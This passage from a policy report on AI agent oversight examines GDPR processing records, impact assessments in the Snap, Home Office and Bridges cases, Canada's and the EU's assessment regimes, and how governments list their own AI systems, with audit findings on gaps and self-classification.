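A company also has to list all its uses of data before it can tell which are high-risk, and that list is most of a processing record. Roccia makes a similar point and expects many companies to keep their records anyway, so "barely anything" will change in practice. EDRi agrees that responsible companies will keep records, but concludes that the exemption will mainly help those least inclined to comply. If so, it would do little to reduce paperwork and would have a larger effect on oversight.

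The savings are uncertain too. The Commission put them at €66 million a year, and EDRi says this figure assumes, without supporting data, that a company spends 30 minutes a year updating its record. Each company would then save half an hour a year. If companies spend much longer than that, they would save more, but authorities could also lose more documentation.

EDRi points out that size is a poor guide to risk, because data brokers, credit scoring firms and AI developers often have fewer than 50 employees. More than 99.9% of EU companies were below even the original limit of 750 employees. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, warned of a "massive erosion of data protection".

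Legislators addressed part of this criticism. EDRi had complained that some companies would need a data protection officer but no processing record, and the final text restores the duty to keep a record for the core activities that make such an officer necessary. A data broker that tracks millions of people will still have to keep one. A small software company that runs customer-service agents for other businesses may not have to, because the exemption also covers firms that process data on others' behalf. Authorities would then lose the list of its customers, which they could have used to find out who uses its agents.

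On balance, the exemption is easier to defend for data protection than it would be for agents. A company that is exempt from keeping the record still has its other GDPR duties, including telling people what data it holds about them if they ask. Those duties would not make up for a missing registry entry when an agent handles little personal data, such as one that orders stock or changes settings in a factory.

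### Fields, updates and retrieval

Article 30 lists what a record must cover but sets no minimum level of detail, and the Irish filler answers show how little some organisations write as a result. The DPC could explain what it expected only after reading the records, four years after the law took effect. A registry could avoid much of this delay because its form can reject a vague answer such as "personal data" on entry, while an authority has to obtain a record before it can object.

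The rules on updating are weaker still. Article 30 gives no deadline for recording a change, although according to the Council of the EU, the preamble to the new exemption refers to "up-to-date records". Nor does the article require organisations to date their entries or keep old versions. Suppose the retailer's agent leaks customers' addresses in March and the authority asks for the record in June. The retailer can lawfully send the June version, and the authority may be unable to tell what the record contained in March, or even whether it included the agent.

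A processing record that arrives on time does not prove that the company had been keeping one, because ten days may be enough for a small company to write a presentable record from nothing. EDRi says that many companies write their record only when an authority demands it. It gives no figures, but the missed deadlines in Ireland are consistent with this. An authority would learn more by also asking for last year's version.

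Ten days is also a long time for an agent. The retailer's would have handled another 400,000 conversations before the record was due.

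## Did impact assessments tell authorities about risk?

An authority looking for dangerous AI agents ought to learn more from an impact assessment than from a processing record, because the assessment should explain what could go wrong. But the GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, and there is only one situation in which they must send one to the authority without being asked.

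### What an assessment contains

Article 35 requires a written assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, particularly those that involve new technology. Three kinds of use always need one: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. In other cases the organisation judges the risk itself, with some help from lists that national authorities publish.

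Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. Its supervisory authority is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about a chatbot on Snapchat, quotes the four parts that every assessment must have. If the hypothetical retailer assessed its refund agent, it might fill them in like this:

1. **A systematic description of the processing and its purposes.** The agent reads order records and customers' messages, sends them to the model's supplier, and grants or refuses refunds.
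2. **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** The agent needs to see the disputed order, but probably not five years of earlier purchases.
3. **An assessment of the risks to people.** A prompt injection could make the agent reveal another customer's address. The agent might also refuse more refunds to people who write poor English.
4. **The measures against those risks.** The agent can open only the orders of the customer it is talking to, and an employee reviews a sample of refusals.

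The first part can describe an agent's permissions, which a processing record has no place for. The retailer must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask customers for their views where appropriate. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if it gives the agent access to payment details.

### The duty to consult the authority

The retailer then has to judge how much risk remains. Under Article 36, an organisation must consult the authority before it starts if its assessment shows that people would be at high risk unless it took steps to protect them. Read literally, this could cover almost every assessment, because organisations write them only when the risk without those steps is likely to be high. Authorities read it more narrowly. In its guidance, the ICO asks for consultation only when an organisation has found a high risk that it cannot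 reduce.

The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more for a complex case. It can also forbid the processing. In principle this is a strong safeguard, because an official reads about the danger before anyone is exposed to it.

In practice, organisations hardly ever consult data protection authorities. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the ICO (2023) disclosed that it had received 30 assessments under Article 36 between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and mid-October 2023. It received ten in 2020–21 and no more than six in any other year. The Netherlands had three consultations in 2023, which Barkhuysen, Bastiaans and colleagues (2025) consider rather low in *Gegevensbescherming*, a review of Dutch data protection law.

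The public learns almost nothing from these consultations. When someone requested the British assessments from 2022–23, the ICO (2023) withheld even their titles, because its staff commit a crime if they disclose such information without lawful authority. It did confirm that it had handled four consultations that year in which a high risk remained. In its other reply, it reported receiving six assessments, perhaps because the two replies count different things.

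### Why deployers have reason to write "medium"

The low numbers may have an innocent explanation, since an organisation that finds a high risk can often reduce it, which is the purpose of an assessment. Nobody knows how many assessments organisations wrote in the same years, so nobody can say what share should have led to a consultation.

But the rule also gives deployers an incentive to underrate risk. A "high" rating may delay the launch by up to 14 weeks and brings in an official who can stop the project. If the deployer rates the risk "medium", it can start at once, and probably nobody outside the organization will ever read the rating.

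The rating is also easy to change. It usually combines judgements of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the retailer rates a leak of addresses as "probable" and "significant", which makes the risk high. If a manager changes "probable" to "possible", the risk may drop to medium, although the agent hasn't changed. An authority would struggle to prove the manager wrong, because nobody can put a reliable figure on the chance of a successful prompt injection.

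Routine checks are unlikely to catch this. *Beslisnota Aanbieding Rijksbreed AVG-onderzoek 2024*, a briefing note from the Dutch prime minister's department (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken), reports that government auditors sampled six of the department's assessments and found all six formally adopted and up to date. An assessment can meet both conditions and still understate the risk. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, the Dutch data protection authority thought that public bodies did not always carry out assessments properly.

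In three British cases, an authority or a court went further and studied the assessment's contents. These cases are exceptions, so they are better evidence of what a close reading can find than of how often anyone does one.

### Snap's chatbot

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in February 2023. It runs on a model from OpenAI. Snap offered it first to paying subscribers, then to all UK users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

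The case began almost by accident, after Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place the day after the full launch, and the ICO then asked to see the impact assessment. Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it, so the ICO issued a formal demand.

Snap eventually sent four versions of its impact assessment, the first dated three days before the launch. It had blacked out links to internal documents in the earlier versions and said that the missing material was not important, but later explained that its detailed risk analysis was in the internal documents listed in the assessment. Irish inspectors had run into a similar problem with processing records full of internal links.

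In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found Snap's assessment of My AI inadequate. Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising, how long it kept each kind of data, or what sensitive information people might reveal. It had not considered how a chatbot might change what users shared, compared with an ordinary search function. It had removed a warning in the app against sharing confidential information, without explaining why. It gave no number of users, although about 35% of My AI's daily users in the first seven weeks were aged 13 to 17.

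All four versions of the assessment rated the risk to teenagers as "high" even after Snap's safeguards, and marked it "accepted". This suggests that Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch. Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that meetings just before the launch had settled on "medium", and that nobody had noticed the error as it was copied from one version to the next.

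The ICO accepted this explanation, although it remarked that Snap had described its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". It reproduced the table of ratings to show why it had opened the investigation. If Snap had written "medium" from the start, the ICO would have had one less reason to investigate. Other companies may well conclude that not writing "high" is safer. An authority could rely more on checkable facts, such as the share of users who are children, because a false number is easier to disprove than an optimistic rating.

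The ICO had threatened to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment. Less than seven weeks later, Snap submitted a fifth version. In it, Snap traced users' data step by step to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. Snap also stated the number of users and how long data would be kept, and analysed the risks to teenagers separately. It concluded that no high risk remained, so it again had no duty to consult the ICO.

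In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version met the legal requirements and closed the case without an order. This did not mean it agreed with Snap's conclusions. For example, Snap had concluded that people would probably be more careful about what they told a chatbot than about what they typed into a search engine. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the issue, but expressly declined to say whether the conclusion was reasonable.

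My AI stayed available throughout. Snap changed its privacy policy, the notice shown to new chatbot users, and its tools for parents. The ICO (2024) said that Snap had carried out a more thorough review and shown that it had appropriate safeguards, and called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

### GPS tags for migrants

The second case began in August 2022, when Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the ICO about a pilot run by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The pilot, which started that June, put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 people who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes. The Home Office wanted to know whether tags would help it keep in touch with asylum seekers and stop them absconding. Privacy International's *GPS tagging of migrants UNLAWFUL, UK authority finds after PI complaint* explains that the complaint relied heavily on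 anonymous accounts that lawyers and charities had collected from people who wore the tags.

The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive it is to track someone's location around the clock. Location data can show where a person prays or which clinic they visit. The Home Office had also not considered that the people it tagged might be especially vulnerable, for example because of their journey to the UK, or might not understand information in English. It could not show that it had considered less intrusive methods. The assessment therefore left out much of what the tagged people could have told the Home Office.

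The ICO ordered the Home Office to improve its policies, its rules on staff access and the information it gave the people it had tagged. It also warned that any future tagging on the same basis would be unlawful. But the pilot had ended in December 2023, more than two months before the order. The ICO did not order the Home Office to delete the data. The Home Office rejected the finding that it had failed to address privacy risks (Trendall, 2024, *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds*).

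Privacy International later obtained and compared Home Office documents from before and after the order. It had made the complaint, so it had reason to look for failures, but it found some improvements. The Home Office now admitted that someone could infer sensitive facts from the places a person had visited. Staff who wanted to see location data from the pilot had to give a reason and ask for a specific period, usually no more than two weeks.

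Other practices stayed the same or got worse. According to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, the Home Office still kept most of the data for six years. New guidance let staff use it to "build an intelligence picture" of possible immigration offences, which the notice for the people concerned did not mention. The Home Office also continued to tag other migrants, such as people facing deportation.

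### Face recognition in South Wales

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd and software compares the faces with a watchlist. He said the police had scanned his face on a shopping street in December 2017 and near an arena in March 2018.

The police had written an impact assessment under a section of British law that places much the same duty on law enforcement. A lower court accepted it in 2019. The court said an assessment falls short if the organisation's approach was "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking", so a mediocre assessment could still pass.

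In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The judges did not think the impact assessment was careless. They rejected some of the criticisms from Bridges and the ICO, which had joined the case, because the police had acknowledged that face recognition might seem intrusive and had said they intended to scan as many people as possible.

The assessment failed because the police were wrong in their main conclusion, that their use of the cameras would respect the right to privacy. The judges found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category on the list was simply "persons where intelligence is required". Because the police missed these gaps, they could not properly assess the resulting risks or propose measures against them.

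Someone who read only the assessment would have seen a reasonable discussion of privacy. This suggests that an authority should read an agent's assessment together with the rules and permissions it describes.

The judges also found that the police had breached a separate duty to consider equality. Nobody had shown that the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, but the police had not done enough to find out. In their defence, the police said that no officer approached anyone until people had checked the software's match, a safeguard that many deployers of agents also offer. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify faces, and that a human check did not excuse the police from looking into the software.

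This case affected the system most. South Wales Police paused its use of the cameras and resumed trials only in March 2022 (Jacques, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, 2022). The force announced a full return in April 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory found that police could run the software at settings that avoided bias (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023). The faulty assessment was only part of the reason for the pause, because the judges had found the use of the cameras unlawful on several grounds.

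### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has tried to leave less to the writer's judgement. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment has about a hundred questions, most of them multiple choice, which cover matters such as whether a decision is reversible and what kind of data the system uses. The answers produce a score, which places the system on one of four levels.

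Higher levels bring stricter duties. At level II, the system may make decisions by itself, but the department must have an outside expert review the system. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

Optimistic answers can still lower the risk score. Suppose a benefits office gets 55% of the possible risk points, which puts its system on level III. If its answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score, and the system drops to level II. The office fills in both parts itself, so a few generous answers about safeguards could remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

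Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can at least see which have filed. By spring 2024, departments had published fewer than twenty assessments, while researchers led from Western University in Ontario had listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Part of the gap is legitimate, because the rules exempt older systems and tools that play no part in decisions about people. But departments decide for themselves whether a tool is exempt. The immigration department, for example, judged that Chinook, software that helps officers process visa applications in bulk, fell outside the rules because officers still made the decisions.

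### Privacy impact assessments in the United States

US federal agencies have had a similar duty for longer. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. A senior official must review the assessment, and the agency should publish it where practical.

Auditors have found that impact assessments can come too late. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on the FBI's face recognition system. The FBI had published an assessment in 2008 and began testing face searches in 2011, but it did not publish an update until September 2015, months after the system went into full operation. For nearly four years, anyone relying on the published assessment would have had an outdated picture of the system.

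Outsiders can do little about a missing assessment. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, over assessments for a planned census question on citizenship. The court held that the group could not sue because it had not shown that the lack of an assessment had harmed it or its members in a way the law was meant to prevent.

Some agencies took the duty much more seriously than others. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compared two projects that used radio chips. The State Department wrote a very brief assessment of its new electronic passports, and improved their security after heavy public criticism. The Department of Homeland Security analysed privacy in its border programme much more thoroughly. Both departments were subject to the same Act, so its wording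 alone cannot explain the difference. The paper attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer, who had a position created by law, expert staff, and support from outside advisers.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires another assessment from certain deployers of high-risk AI systems. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A company outside these groups that uses a hiring agent does not have to write one, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

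Before first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It must also identify the specific harms to those groups, explain how people will oversee the system, and say what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. These requirements suit agents better than those in Article 35 because they cover harm that has little to do with personal data.

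The deployer also has to send the results to the market surveillance authority whatever level of risk it finds, so it can't avoid this step by rating the risk "medium". But the authority does not have to approve the assessment, or even reply, before the deployer starts using the system.

During the 2026 changes to the Act, industry pressed legislators to weaken or remove the duty, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations. The duty survived, but deployers may now quote or refer to their data protection assessment wherever it already meets a requirement of Article 27. EDRi accepts that this can prevent duplication but worries that deployers will simply assert that the data protection assessment covers everything.

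Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that closes a claim when the applicant misses a deadline. A data protection assessment might deal mainly with who can read the files and how the office encrypts them, since EDRi says most organisations concentrate on data security. It could easily leave out the applicant who was in hospital when the deadline passed and cannot reach a person. If the office's other assessment only cites this one, the authority will not learn about the problem from either.

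This prediction is plausible, but it can't be tested until the duty applies in December 2027. Snap's first four versions were data protection assessments too, and the ICO provisionally found that they did not even cover data protection properly. EDRi hopes a template from the Commission's AI Office will make the difference between the two assessments clear. A separate field for each affected group, for example, would make a bare reference to another document easier to spot.

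### What went with real use of the documents

In all three British cases, someone noticed the system first and asked about its assessment afterwards. Under Article 36, the assessment is supposed to alert the authority to the system, but this depends on how the deployer rates the risk. An authority that waits for deployers to report high risks will therefore miss many of them. Complaints seem to be a better trigger, provided people know which system affected them.

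It also helps if a particular person has to read the assessment. The privacy officer at Homeland Security could raise objections while the department was still designing its programme. A market surveillance authority will have less influence if it receives thousands of assessments and the law sets no deadline for reading them.

Publishing impact assessments let outsiders notice that some were missing in Canada and some were late in the United States. There is less evidence that publication changed the systems themselves. The State Department improved its passports, but after criticism of the whole project rather than of its few paragraphs on privacy.

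The power to stop a system had the clearest effect. Snap produced four inadequate versions of its assessment in three months, then wrote a much better one within weeks of the ICO's threat to stop its system. South Wales Police stopped using its cameras after it lost in court. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of this power from other pressures, such as bad publicity. The power also does little if the authority uses it too late. The order against the Home Office came 18 months after the complaint, when the pilot had already ended. In that time, a deployer could change an AI agent's model and permissions several times.

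## What happened when governments listed their own AI systems?

Several governments now publish lists of the AI their own agencies use. These lists show how well large organisations can find and describe their AI systems when told to, and any registry of agents will depend on that ability. The lists cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to models that choose tax returns for audit, so agents are only some of the entries. The US federal list is the best documented because auditors have repeatedly compared it with what agencies had.

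### The US federal inventory

A presidential order in December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their AI systems, and Congress made the requirement law two years later. The government calls the list an inventory, and the public can read much of it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, decides what they must report.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their lists by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Each entry describes a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must include uses that are in development or in trials, and AI that contractors supply. They should also list anything they are unsure about including.

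The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. The Defense Department alone had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide mistakes.

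To keep the list manageable, OMB lets agencies report twenty everyday uses in bulk. An agency whose offices all use AI to summarise long reports, for example, can report that once. The twenty uses also include writing code, booking travel accommodation and managing the security controls of computer systems. An agency could therefore report an agent that changes its firewall settings in the same entry as a program that only suggests changes, unless it decides that the agent's use is "high-impact".

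The form has 23 questions for other uses, plus nine more for high-impact uses in full operation. They cover the supplier, the problem the AI should solve, and whether personal data is involved, but not what actions a system can take or which accounts it can use. The closest question is a request to describe the system's outputs, so a reader may not be able to tell an agent that drafts payments from one that makes them.

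OMB's combined list for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in development or in trials.

The list's growth rate is less certain. GovExec reports a 105% increase over 2024, and Brookings reports 69%. They start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, while Brookings' percentage implies about 2,140. The lower figure is probably an early count that agencies later added to.

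### What auditors found in the lists

The first government-wide review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Five of the twenty had given complete information about every use. The other fifteen had left out required details, such as whether a system was in operation, or entered them inaccurately. Two agencies had listed software they later decided was not AI.

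GAO told all fifteen agencies to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its next inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. A separate GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that the department did not verify whether its entries described their systems correctly. One of the two cybersecurity uses it had listed as AI was not AI.

These reviews mostly checked entries that agencies had already written. To find missing systems, auditors had to look inside an agency, as they did at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority.

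#### The tax authority

The IRS's internal list had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at least one fault in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth lacked basic facts about their status, such as whether they were active or paused. At least a tenth did not name every part of the IRS involved, so an official with a question about a model might ask the wrong office.

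The IRS had also listed many uses late. It had started 43 of them before it published its first list in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a tool that looks for employees who might misuse its systems, and the tool appeared on the list 31 months later, in June 2025. Under IRS policy at that point, staff were supposed to list a new use as soon as they started it.

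The IRS left some tools off its list entirely, including the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly through biometric checks. Officials told GAO they had not known ID.me was using AI. The criminal investigation unit also left out several tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases. These omissions matter more than a missing benefit statement because both kinds of tool can have serious consequences for the people they are used on.

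The public saw much less than the auditors did. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses on its internal list and 49 on the public one. By June 2025 it had marked 65 of its 126 uses as sensitive or as exempt research, which left 61 it could publish. Only 25 of those appeared individually in the next public list, in January 2026. Some of the others may have ended or moved to the bulk list, but officials said the responsible offices or the Treasury had asked to withhold some.

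#### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI systems until 12 March 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* describes a different reason for almost every year without one.

The agency had been using machine learning since 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but from 2021 to 2023 it believed that it had nothing to report, because the officials in charge of the list had asked only its central technology office. In 2024 they drew up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on the agency's website to publish an inventory by December, but they never did. Officials later could not explain why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The agency paused all its AI in March 2025.

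The list that the Small Business Administration (SBA) finally published had seven entries, all for projects in early development. Six months later, the agency's inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the project high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a business's loan as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

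The agency accepted the recommendations of GAO and the inspector general. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require it to carry out GAO's recommendations and to send two committees a plan within 45 days.

#### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found thirteen AI uses that the department had recorded at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department also kept 66 uses off the public list without a formal justification.

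In February 2026 GAO found that the department's latest inventory did contain the required information. But some of that information is vague. In the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, the answer to the question about monitoring for harm is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." This is as uninformative as the phrase "appropriate security" that Irish inspectors found in processing records.

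### California, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Other governments' lists have similar gaps. Their totals aren't directly comparable, because each list covers a different range of systems.

**California** passed a law in 2023 that requires its Department of Technology to list all high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. These are systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on jobs, housing, health care or criminal justice. The department surveyed roughly 200 state bodies. According to its first report, none of them used such a system.

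The news site CalMatters challenged this result in 2025, pointing out that California's prisons use software to score how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The state's unemployment office had used software to score claims for fraud during the pandemic. The office stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. The Department of Technology replied that it relied on agencies to report accurately. The department has to repeat the exercise every year, but the law sets no penalty for a wrong answer.

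**The United Kingdom** introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for describing algorithms to the public, in 2021. It was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. The requirement is government policy, not law, and covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

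By November 2024, *The Guardian* reported, no ministry had published a record under the new duty, and the whole collection contained nine records. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had by then found more than 50 automated tools in government, largely through freedom-of-information requests. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 32 were using AI.

The government published a batch of records within weeks of the news report. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. The number has risen since, which suggests that departments could have written many of these records earlier.

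The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Parliament had pressed for more openness after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The government asked its organisations to register their algorithms but did not make registration a general legal duty.

In 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, and only about 5% were in the government's algorithm register. Part of this gap is legitimate, because many systems were experiments or posed little risk, and the government wanted the most consequential algorithms registered first. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, so they could not reliably tell which were the most consequential.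 The government aimed to register those by the end of 2025, and the register has grown considerably since the audit.

**Canada** published its first federal AI register in November 2025, though no law required it to. The register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. It is longer than the Western University researchers' list of about 300 tools, partly because it includes systems that institutions are still exploring.

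Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees the federal administration, instead built the first version of its register largely from existing documents, such as published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. This let it produce a long list without waiting for every institution to fill in a new form. But any system missing from those documents would also be missing from the register.

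| List | Basis | Official entries | Independent evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Law | 3,611 (2025) | No full count; auditors found unlisted systems in several agencies |
| California | Law | No high-risk systems (first report) | No full count; journalists named examples |
| United Kingdom | Government policy | 33 (January 2025) | More than 50 tools (2024) |
| Netherlands | Government policy | About 5% of the AI systems the auditors counted | 433 AI systems in 70 organisations (2024) |
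| Canada | Government policy | More than 400 (November 2025) | About 300 tools (2024) |

Nobody knows how many AI systems any of these governments uses. Even the Dutch auditors relied on what organisations told them, so the true number may be higher than 433. Still, organisations named far more systems when auditors asked them directly than they had put in the register.

### Why the lists had gaps

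#### Unclear definitions

An agency can follow the rules carefully and still report a different total from one year to the next. NASA reported 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman said that its use had not changed much and attributed the increase to research projects it had not reported before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's new entries alone were enough to make science the most common purpose on the federal list.

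The definition of AI has also changed. In 2023, US agencies had to list every regression model, a common type of statistical model that can be as simple as a line fitted to data, but in 2024 they no longer had to list them all. An IRS office could therefore have added a simple forecasting model one year and removed it the next without changing the model itself.

Staff were also unsure whether purchased software counted. The IRS's criminal investigators told GAO that the 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools. After OMB clarified the rules, the investigators planned to list seven more uses, so a better definition helps. But it would not have been enough in the ID.me case, because officials can't apply a definition to AI they don't know a contractor is using. About 80% of the IRS's listed uses involved a contractor, and the agency had not searched thousands of its contract documents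 for others.

#### Self-classification

Agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact. The label applies when the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must do extra work for these uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

This gives agencies a reason to argue that a person, not the AI, is the principal basis for a decision. For example, Homeland Security did not class ELITE as high-impact. ELITE extracts people's addresses from criminal records and warrants for immigration enforcement, and officers check the addresses before acting. The 2025 list contains 110 uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact but then decided were not.

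Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 lists to see how labels had changed. Of the uses that agencies had put in the riskier categories in 2024, they labeled 85% high-impact in 2025 and removed the risk label from 32. Nine of these 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a risk label.

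These figures do not show that agencies widely evaded the rules. Most kept the label when they could have tried to drop it, and the new definition is narrower than the old one, which also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision. The bigger problem is the test itself. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part.

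The same problem would arise with agents. Suppose a benefits office has an agent that recommends which claims to stop, and an employee approves 300 recommendations a day. The office could truthfully say that a person makes every decision, although the employee has less than two minutes for each.

#### Too few staff

In 2024 the IRS set up a team to manage its list of AI systems and review each entry. The team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in the 2025 government job cuts and stopped the reviews. A proper review takes time because someone has to meet the people who run a system and learn how it works.

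The team then began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and the office responsible. Officials said they preferred an incomplete entry to none. This was sensible for such a small team, since an auditor can follow up a bare entry but not a missing one. It also helps explain the blank fields that GAO found.

The cuts were only part of the cause. The IRS had omitted some tools and listed others late while the team was still at full strength, and GAO had found incomplete lists at fifteen agencies more than a year before the cuts. At the Small Business Administration, the main problem was that only a few people knew how the list worked, and they had written nothing down. A larger staff might not have prevented that, but a short written procedure would probably have helped.

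#### No penalty

Neither the US law nor OMB's instructions set a fine for an agency that leaves out a system or misses a deadline. The Small Business Administration failed to publish a list for years, and the main consequences were critical reports and a bill that repeats the auditors' recommendations.

The lack of a penalty also affects the quality of entries. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A reader cannot tell from an empty field whether the agency skipped a safeguard, such as testing, or did it and didn't report it.

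OMB did set one deadline with a real consequence, which required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to certain high-impact uses by April 2026 or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their lists around that time, adding details to some entries but in some cases removing the high-impact label instead. The threat of having to switch a system off evidently got agencies to review their entries, but it also gave them a reason to drop the label. A penalty of this kind therefore works best when someone else can check the classification.

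### What the lists achieved

The US inventories let people measure how quickly the government was adopting new kinds of AI. In eleven agencies, reported uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Changes in reporting make these figures imprecise, but they probably don't explain all of the ninefold increase, because total reported AI uses in those agencies only about doubled.

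Agencies also learned about their own systems. The IRS found older tools as it expanded its list, and began to add entries for ID.me after GAO objected to their absence. The list also exposed duplication. GAO found that five parts of the IRS had obtained at least six tools from different suppliers to extract data from paper tax forms. In another case, two offices had separate AI tools to analyse the same tax form. Staff in one office said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner. This gives managers a practical reason to keep a good list, even if they care little about outside scrutiny.

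The lists were most useful to outsiders when they could be compared with earlier entries or another list. Brookings found the 32 lost risk labels by comparing two years of entries, and could have traced more uses if every agency had kept the same identification number for each use. In Britain, *The Guardian* and the Public Law Project could show how little the government had disclosed because they could compare the official collection with the charity's own list.

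It is less clear whether the lists made any system safer. *AI in Action*, an official US web page about the 2024 inventory, reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the uses that affected people's rights had a way to appeal or opt out. The public could at least see from these figures where safeguards were missing. However, the agencies supplied the figures themselves, and they may have introduced the safeguards only because other rules required them.

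Some of this information later disappeared. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI uses than any other agency, described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 entries were less detailed. The department may still have had the same protections, but veterans could not tell from the 2025 list alone.

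## Which agents should be registered, and what counts as one entry?

Some agencies reported very different numbers of AI systems from one year to the next, although their use of AI had barely changed. To avoid this, a law on agents must define which agents belong on the register and what counts as a single agent, and it must do so before anyone designs a form.

### Three positions on scope

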